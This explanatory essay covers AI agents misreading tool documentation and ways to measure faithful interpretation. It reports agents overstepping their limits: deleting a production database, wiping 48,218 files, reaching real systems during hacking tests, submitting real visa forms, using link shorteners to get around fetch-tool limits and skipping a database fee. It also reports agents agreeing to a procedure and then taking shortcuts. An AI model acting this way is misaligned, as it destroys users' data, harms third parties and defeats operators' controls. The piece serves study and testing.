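| Whether it could undo the deletion | Deletion through the API was permanent |
| Whether the backups would survive | "wiping a volume deletes all backups", as Crane quotes it |
| Whether the deletion could reach production | Apparently nothing direct |

The last question mattered most, and the best evidence on it is an August copy of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which describes a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment. It lists separate calls for updating a volume and updating a volume instance, but its only call for deleting storage applies to the volume. A careful reader might infer that one volume can have instances in several environments, and that deleting the volume removes them all. This inference is reasonable, like guessing that archived records survive because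 there is a separate call for deleting them, but Railway doesn't confirm it on the page.

Reading the documentation might therefore not have prevented the loss. The agent would have learned that the deletion was permanent, but that can seem harmless to an agent that thinks the volume contains only test data. The more useful part of the page describes read-only calls that list a project's volumes and give the details of a volume in a particular environment. Using them first would probably have shown that the volume belonged to production. Neither Crane nor Railway explains whether the two environments shared a volume or the agent used the wrong ID, but looking up the volume would have taken seconds and should have exposed either problem.

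### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID and hadn't read Railway's documentation on the subject. It quoted two of its rules, one against guessing and one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them, and said it had broken every principle it was given.

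Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The model wrote its answer from the text in its context, which by then included the rules, the deletion and a user who had just lost his data. It could have produced the same apology whether or not it had considered the scope of the deletion beforehand. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises taking the details "with a grain of salt" for this reason. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it had guessed about staging. The best evidence of a guess would be any reasoning the agent wrote before the call, and Crane's post contains none.

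The agent may also have overstated its violation of one of the rules, which applied to git commands. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent followed the rule as written but violated its evident purpose of stopping agents from destroying things without permission. Perhaps the agent took the rule literally while it worked and considered the purpose only after Crane's question. The rule against guessing applies more directly. If the agent's account is right, it didn't read Railway's manual, but it had its own instructions in context and acted against them.

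### Failures that better reading wouldn't fix

The token gave the agent access to everything in Crane's Railway account. Crane writes that he did not know a token for managing domains could delete a database, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. So Crane, too, had a false belief about a tool. He blames Railway for not warning him when he created the token.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a narrower token. Crane complains that Railway doesn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including a project token that customers can restrict to one environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. A token restricted to staging would presumably have stopped the call. A confirmation that only a person could give, or a 48-hour delay, would also have protected the data, however badly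 the agent had read the documentation.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, and Railway had a product to defend. But the two accounts agree on the command, the overly powerful token and the immediate deletion, so these facts are fairly reliable.

Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Its command-line manual also says that the command for deleting a file on a volume "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent", but it doesn't mention a similar restriction on deleting a whole volume.

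Railway didn't update all of its documentation at the same time. The August copy of the API page still describes deletion as permanent and doesn't mention the 48 hours in which it can be undone. This mistake should make an agent more cautious about deleting something, but a customer who has just deleted the wrong volume might not realise they can still undo it, and might lose data they could have recovered.

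Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a fixed set limits which calls an agent can make, but the agent can still misunderstand one of them or apply it to the wrong volume. Railway also offers written "skills" for agents, which explain what an environment is and what to check before deploying. These might have corrected the PocketOS agent's guess, but only if it had loaded them for a task that began as routine work in staging.

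### 48,218 files and a Windows link

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* based its account on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted. Coverage by several other outlets appears to rely on the same post, so it doesn't independently confirm the report.

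The problem apparently began while the agent was setting up a test environment, according to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* explains that the agent had written its own cleanup script, which failed to recognise certain Windows links (identified as junctions in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). The script also damaged the local Git data, which developers would normally use to restore lost files.

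A junction makes a folder in one place appear in another. Suppose a test folder contains a junction to the real project. A script that clears the test folder should remove the junction and leave the project alone. If the script treats the junction as an ordinary folder, it deletes the project's files. The deletion command looks correct because it names only the test folder.

This accident happened because of how a tool behaves, but there's no sign that the agent misread a document about it. The agent wrote the script, so it probably relied on what it remembered about Windows from training, as models do when they write deprecated library calls. It may never have looked up how junctions work. It's also unclear from the reports whether the agent knew that the folder contained a junction. If it didn't, even a perfect understanding of the manual might not have helped. Testing the script on a dummy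 folder that contained a junction to another dummy folder would have revealed the mistake safely.

### Real systems described as simulations

An agent can also do harm because its environment has been described to it incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions had therefore not misread them.

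Anthropic tested whether the misunderstanding suggested by that false statement caused the incidents, and found it an incomplete explanation. Researchers edited the transcript of a run by Claude Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, but it still took offensive actions. Editing the text and rerunning the model is a better way to find a cause than asking the model, because it shows whether the supposed misunderstanding affected what the model did. Nobody has published a similar test of the PocketOS agent, for example by adding a sentence to its context about the scope of a volume deletion.

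Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious cases. In one category, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, but Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August after practice environments failed to load. The forms alone don't show whether an agent misunderstood its environment by mistaking the live site for the practice one, or knew the practice site was down and exceeded its task by using the real one instead.

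Another category involves restrictions on a tool. Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Whether this was a misreading depends on what the limits were for and what Claude knew about them. Shortening an address is sensible if the tool rejected it for being too long, but defeats the limit's purpose if the developer wants to keep the agent away from certain sites. An error message such as "address not allowed" would fit either case. The developer could remove the doubt by stating the reason for the limit, although an agent could still ignore it.

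A fee leaves less room for doubt about whether an agent misunderstood a restriction. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A fee is normally a condition of access, so if Claude knew about it, it most likely understood the restriction and bypassed it.

### Counting accidents

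Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, but it doesn't disclose how many there were. Rijo points out that the report also omits the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. The report shows that these failures can happen, but readers can't use it to calculate how often they do.

Even an exact count of incidents can be hard to turn into a rate. For the September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached a real system. The count also depends on how well the search works. An earlier scan of roughly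 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four, because it missed a set of runs with internet access.

Public accident reports have no such denominator, and people don't post about an agent that skips the documentation and guesses right. Tests can't supply the missing rate either, because the 40 to 48% rate of destructive behaviour that *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives for Opus 4.6 comes from runs that began with prepared text, not from ordinary use.

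## How faithful interpretation can be measured

An accident report rarely shows whether an agent misread its documentation, because nobody controlled what the agent read and nobody recorded what it understood. Researchers can do both in a well-designed test, but most benchmarks score only whether the agent completed the task.

### What a success rate hides

An agent can complete a task without reading anything relevant. In tests by Xu and colleagues, when the documentation didn't explain how a tool numbered the months, inexperienced agents always succeeded if January was 1, but only 40% of the time if it was 0. Their 70% average therefore doesn't measure how well they read the documentation.

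Even the 40% is misleading, because some agents probably sent the wrong month, fetched the stored result and corrected it. Across the four settings that the documentation didn't explain, 47% of first calls used the wrong meaning but only 37% of runs failed, so agents must have corrected the mistake in at least a tenth of runs.

A test of interpretation should score the agent's first call that changes anything separately from the final result. That call shows how the agent understood the documentation before the software's behaviour could correct that understanding. The final result also depends on how well the agent checks its work.

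An agent can also fail after reading correctly, as happened when Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with a wrong filter name. And the final result can look fine even when the agent broke a rule. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer, Alice, who asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's credit card. The database then contains an ordinary reservation with one more bag, and no sign that the wrong person asked for it. In about 60% of the paper's runs in which an agent broke a rule, the final database alone couldn't reveal the violation.

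Researchers have several ways to look beyond the result.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request and compare the calls | Calls that change with irrelevant phrasing | A mistake the agent makes every time |
| Reverse a meaning stated in the document | Whether the agent's behaviour follows the text | Errors unrelated to the reversed sentence |
| Ask what the text requires, then watch the agent act | Rules the agent understood but broke | Rules it noticed only because of the question |
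| Compare readings across models or people | Text with more than one plausible meaning | Misreadings that all the readers share |
| Turn the prose into executable checks | Calls that break a stated rule | Mistakes in the translation from prose |

### Rewording the request

Comparing an agent's tool calls for reworded requests is a form of metamorphic testing, a technique for software whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, paraphrasing an input should leave a language model's output unchanged (*From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that such tests caught 11% of the failures that traditional testing missed, but that some false alarms were unavoidable.

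Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, applied the idea to tool documentation. They describe faulty documentation as underspecified, overspecified or ill-specified, which roughly means that it contains too little, too much or the wrong thing. Their program, ToolFuzz, looks for requests that make a tool crash and requests that lead the agent to a wrong answer. For crashes, it generates varied inputs, finds ones that make the tool fail, and has a language model write user requests that could lead an agent to send them. For wrong answers, it works as follows:

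1. A language model writes a request with some words left blank, such as a question about a "[venue]" in a "[city]".
2. The model fills each blank with phrases that mean the same thing, such as "SF", "San Francisco" and "San Francisco CA".
3. The agent answers every version, and ToolFuzz records what the agent sent to the tool and what the tool returned.
4. ToolFuzz checks whether all the calls were identical and whether all the results were identical. Different calls for the same request suggest that the documentation doesn't settle how to fill in the arguments.
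5. A language model answers the same requests, and ToolFuzz takes the majority answer as the expected one. A model then rates the agent's answers from 1 to 10 for similarity to it, with 5 as the threshold.
6. ToolFuzz reports the requests as faulty only if the calls differ, the results differ and the answers don't match the expected one.

The last step is strict because each comparison is unreliable on its own. A map service may treat "SF" and "San Francisco" identically, so different calls can be harmless, and a live service may return different results for identical calls. But an agent that makes the same wrong call every time passes the comparison of calls, so ToolFuzz won't report it. Default readings can easily cause this error. For example, an agent that assumes 1 is the highest priority will probably send 1 however the user phrases the request.

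The researchers tested ToolFuzz mainly on 32 public tools from LangChain, a software library for building agents. They compared it with two simpler methods, in which a language model wrote test requests from the documentation alone or from the documentation and the code. The table shows the results of the search for wrong answers.

| Method | Requests tried | Reported as faulty | Confirmed by hand | False alarms |
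|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 46% |
| Model with documentation | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 91% |
| Model with documentation and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 92% |

Nearly half of ToolFuzz's reports were wrong, so a developer would have to check them all. Even so, the developer would waste far more effort per real fault with the simpler methods.

A confirmed ToolFuzz report means that the agent gave a wrong answer, but the agent may still have read the documentation correctly. In one case ToolFuzz found, the user wanted papers on cancer from 2020 that used RNA technology. The agent put "2020" among the search words for PubMed, a database of medical research, and got a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a syntax for publication dates, but the tool's documentation didn't mention it. After the researchers added the syntax to the documentation, the agent used it and found a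 paper from November 2020.

Milev and colleagues also had a language model use the reports to rewrite the documentation. Success rates rose by 6 to 11 percentage points on three sets of tools. Much of this gain came from rewriting alone, since the best rewrite without the reports was only 1 to 5 points behind. The benchmarks had 193 and 54 tasks, and the researchers tested on only part of each, so chance may explain some of the difference.

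### Reversing the text

To catch an agent that is consistently wrong, a tester can change the document instead of the request. Suppose text A states that 1 is the highest priority, text B states that 4 is, and the documents are otherwise identical. The user always asks for the highest priority. A call "means A" if it sends 1, the value that text A calls for. The agent's document sensitivity is then:

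document sensitivity = P(call means A | text states A) − P(call means A | text states B)

The score is 1 if the agent always follows the text, 0 if the text makes no difference, and −1 if the agent always does the opposite. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that every agent sends either 1 or 4.

| Invented agent | Sends 1 with text A | Sends 1 with text B | Document sensitivity |
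|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Follows its default | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |

With text A alone, the two agents look almost equally good, at 95% and 90% correct. With text B, the first is still 95% correct, but the second is only 15% correct. If a test uses both texts equally often, the average success rate is (1 + document sensitivity) / 2, which is 95% for the first agent and 52.5% for the second. With 100 runs per text, the second agent's document sensitivity of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so it would be indistinguishable from zero.

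A third version that leaves out the direction of the scale would show the agent's default. If the agent that reads the text sends the value 1 in 80% of runs with this version, text A raises that rate by 15 percentage points and text B lowers it by 75. Most of the evidence therefore comes from text B, which contradicts the default.

Document sensitivity isn't an established term, and no published study seems to report exactly this difference for tool documentation. Its closest relative is a test of instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions twice, asking once for the correct option and once for an incorrect one. They calculated how often a model ignored the reversal:

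failure rate = P(correct option when asked for an incorrect one | correct option when asked normally)

Counting only questions the model answered correctly the first time separates ignoring the instruction from not knowing the answer. On reading questions for middle-school students, the failure rate was 96% for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and 4% for one with 27 billion. But on one set of arithmetic problems, where the reversed instruction was to give twice the answer, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than a model a third of its size.

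Other measures use the probabilities of all possible answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures how much a passage changes these probabilities, and *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a passage moves them towards a chosen target. These scores can capture a shift too small to change the model's answer. Document sensitivity is cruder, but a tester can calculate it from a log of calls.

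Reversal can also show whether a model relies on a tool's name more than its description. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studies small models that choose among options, each with a short name and a written definition. One model was about 85% accurate on ordinary classification tasks with or without the definitions. When the names were replaced by A and B, it was 80% accurate using the definitions alone. The model could therefore use the definitions, but hardly did when the names were informative. In another test, where only the definitions contained the rule, replacing meaningful names with neutral ones raised accuracy by 15 points.

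Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice, changing the names but keeping the definitions. If the answers differ, the names are affecting the decision. A tester could do the same with an agent by giving "archive_record" a neutral name. Models in commercial agents are much larger and may rely less on names, but the check would work the same way.

Rewording and reversal tests work best together. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that judge whether an agent has complied with a written safety policy. A judge that ignored the policy would pass any rewording test, because its verdicts would never change, but it would fail a reversal test, in which a strict policy becomes lenient. Four small commercial models changed 32 to 71% of their verdicts after such a reversal, almost always in the expected direction, so their verdicts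 clearly depended on the policy.

The same models also changed verdicts when the policy was reworded in ways that three human annotators judged to preserve its meaning. Models can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so the researchers ran each prompt three times and subtracted this background rate. Rewording still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive edit for three of the four models.

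### Misreading or disregard

An agent with low document sensitivity may have misread the text, never opened it, or understood it and done something else. A tester can check the log to see whether the agent opened the file. To find out whether the agent misread the text or disregarded it, the tester can ask the agent what the text requires and, in a separate run, watch what it does.

| | Call follows the text | Call breaks the text |
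|---|---|---|
| **Agent explains the text correctly** | Probably a faithful reading | Probably disregard, or a slip in applying the rule |
| **Agent explains the text wrongly** | Probably luck | Probably a misreading |

The tester has to question the agent about a rule and observe whether it follows the rule in separate runs. A question asked before the task draws the agent's attention to the rule, and an explanation given afterwards may be an excuse. An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so the tester needs many runs of each kind.

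Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, used this design to study whether models know when they need a tool. On tasks that required no external tools, Qwen3-max had a pass rate of 96%, but it scored only 13% for identifying which tools it needed and 19% for the tools it called. It often got the right answer while making unnecessary calls, which the pass rate didn't show. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) looked for the same problem in models' internal activity. Most of the mismatches arose in the step from recognising the need for a tool to acting on it.

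An agent's promise to follow an instruction is also evidence that it understood the instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) subtracts how often agents follow a procedure from how often they agree to follow it. When told to open files one at a time, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and then took a shortcut in all ten. Removing the tools that allowed such shortcuts raised compliance from 0% to 75%, which is hard to explain if the agents had misread the instruction. Current models may behave differently from the older ones tested. Nine people who read only the agents' messages failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, so this kind of test requires a log of the agent's tool calls.

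Quan and colleagues used records of messages and calls to sort the rules their agents broke by cause.

| Cause | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No document stated the rule | 45 | 44 |
| The agent didn't try to follow the stated rule | 27 | 32 |
| The agent tried to follow the stated rule but misapplied it | 17 | 45 |

Most of the misreadings are probably among the misapplied rules, although an agent may also ignore a rule that it has misread as not applying. About half of DeepSeek's violations involved no stated rule that it could have misread. Given the same documents, Qwen misapplied more than twice as many rules as DeepSeek.

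### Turning prose into checks

To find these violations, Quan and colleagues built AgenTest, which turns prose into tests. It collects rules from an agent's instructions and tool definitions, and has a language model suggest others that a business of that kind would expect. It then divides each rule into separate situations. For example, an airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. One of the resulting tests looks like this:

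```
Given  the customer booked more than 24 hours ago,
       the airline has not cancelled the flight,
       the ticket is not business class,
       and the customer has no insurance
When   the customer asks to cancel
Then   the agent must not cancel
```

The test booking has to rule out all four reasons for allowing a cancellation. If the booking were only too old, it might still be a business ticket, and an agent that correctly cancelled it would fail the test.

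AgenTest finds or creates a suitable reservation, has a simulated customer make the request, and checks the agent's messages, calls and changes to the database. It also varies the customer's behaviour, for example by having the customer state something false or narrowly miss a condition. DeepSeek's agents broke 6 rules in 504 runs with straightforward customers, and 89 in a set of 1,512 runs that included both kinds of customer.

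AgenTest is weakest at translating prose into tests. Human reviewers judged 88% of its 551 tests correct. The share was 100% for tests from tool definitions, 91% for tests from the agent's instructions, and 81% for tests based on the model's general knowledge. Of the 66 incorrect tests, 30 had no support in the source, 19 contradicted the documents, and 17 left out a condition. One incorrect test forbade duplicate items in an exchange, although the tool's documentation explicitly allowed them, so an agent that read the documentation correctly could have failed it.

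Reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations (83%) that AgenTest reported for DeepSeek, but only 7 of the 28 failures that τ²-bench's own scoring reported. An agent can fail a τ²-bench task without breaking any rule, which may explain much of the difference. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes another program, which compares documentation with software tests. On 9,482 pairs, 72% of its reports were right, but it found only 48% of the cases it should have.

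### When the text has no single right answer

If a text supports two readings, a test that accepts only one of them partly rewards luck, so the tester has to identify ambiguous texts first. Disagreement among readers is useful evidence of ambiguity, as it was for model specifications, but agreement among models doesn't show that a text is clear. In the people search that Li and colleagues studied, twelve models mostly made the same wrong guesses.

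Weng and colleagues instead used human labels, treating a case as ambiguous if its labels differed under strict and lenient standards. They scored ambiguous cases separately. A judge's change of verdict may reflect real uncertainty if the case is ambiguous, but it is an error if the case is clear and the policy's meaning hasn't changed.

When documentation is ambiguous, a test can score whether the agent recognised the gap, chose a safe or reversible action, asked or checked, and disclosed its assumption. The table applies these criteria to the example of the user who wants a contract off the active list, where the manual's only description is "Archives the record."

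| What the agent did | Recognised the gap | Acted safely | Asked or checked | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived the contract and reported success | No sign of it | No | No | No |
| Archived it and reported assuming that it was recoverable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Saved a copy, archived the contract and reported success | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Archived a dummy record, found it gone, and told the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

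Combining these into one score would hide important differences. The agent that disclosed its assumption was more honest than the one that silently saved a copy, but the first agent's user may have lost the contract.

Each ambiguous text also needs a clear counterpart, as in the paired tasks of *AgentAbstain*. The tester can then take the rate at which the agent asks or checks with the ambiguous text and subtract the rate with the clear one. For example, an agent that asks in 80% of ambiguous tasks and 75% of clear ones asks habitually and shows little sign of recognising gaps.

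A tester can score disclosure by classifying the agents' final answers, as Li and colleagues did after empty search results. They also ran searches that returned real records, and the agents didn't deny that people existed. The false denials after empty results therefore weren't just a general tendency to answer "none".

### Who decides what the text means

A score for faithful interpretation depends on which reading the tester treats as correct. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses the term "policy gap" for a difference between the policy an agent receives and the one its organisation requires. An agent can follow the written policy faithfully and still break the required one. Quan and colleagues count the bag on Bob's reservation as a bug, although no document stated that customers could change only their own reservations. They attribute such bugs to the agent as a whole, including its instructions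 and tools. That makes sense for a company testing its product, but a test of faithful interpretation shouldn't penalise a model for missing an unwritten rule.

The reference answer for a reading test should come from people who see only what the agent sees and who agree on the answer before any agent runs. If they can't agree, the text should be classed as ambiguous. These readers may still share assumptions that other people wouldn't make, but the agents' results can't influence their choice. In the basic economy case, by contrast, the argument over the correct reading began after Claude had failed the task.

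A model used as a judge may also share the tested model's misreadings. If both wrongly assume that 1 is the highest priority, the judge will approve the wrong call. ToolFuzz has this problem because a model supplies its expected answers. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, since the models that made the same guesses in the people search came from eight families.

In Weng and colleagues' tests, 18 to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases where the policy's meaning hadn't changed. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy than when they repeated the same prompt, but 31% of its changes were still on such clear cases.

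Testers can rely less on judges by using ordinary programs for anything a program can check, such as the value of an argument or the order of calls. In AgenTest's runs with straightforward customers, 85% of the checks were of this type. For the rest, testers can give the judge the original and reversed versions of a document and confirm that the judge's verdict reverses too.

### What simulated tools leave out

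Live services can be unreliable, so some benchmarks replace them with a language model that imitates their responses. Li and colleagues object that such a simulator follows the documentation, which doesn't mention that a service will silently ignore a parameter. An agent may therefore look reliable in the simulation but fail with the real service.

A simulated tool is adequate for measuring document sensitivity, because that depends only on the agent's call. It also lets the tester reverse the documentation without risking real data. To test whether an agent notices false documentation, the tester needs a tool that behaves differently from its documentation. This can be a real service or one built for the purpose, like the calendar and task list in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

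Real services also require more controls. One search returned 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042 two calls later, so Li and colleagues allowed for small differences when comparing results. They also discarded 37 altered calls to services that gave different results when the researchers repeated the original call. Their method had classified 17 of these as cases where the service gave the altered value another meaning, but the results may have been changing whether or not the value was altered.
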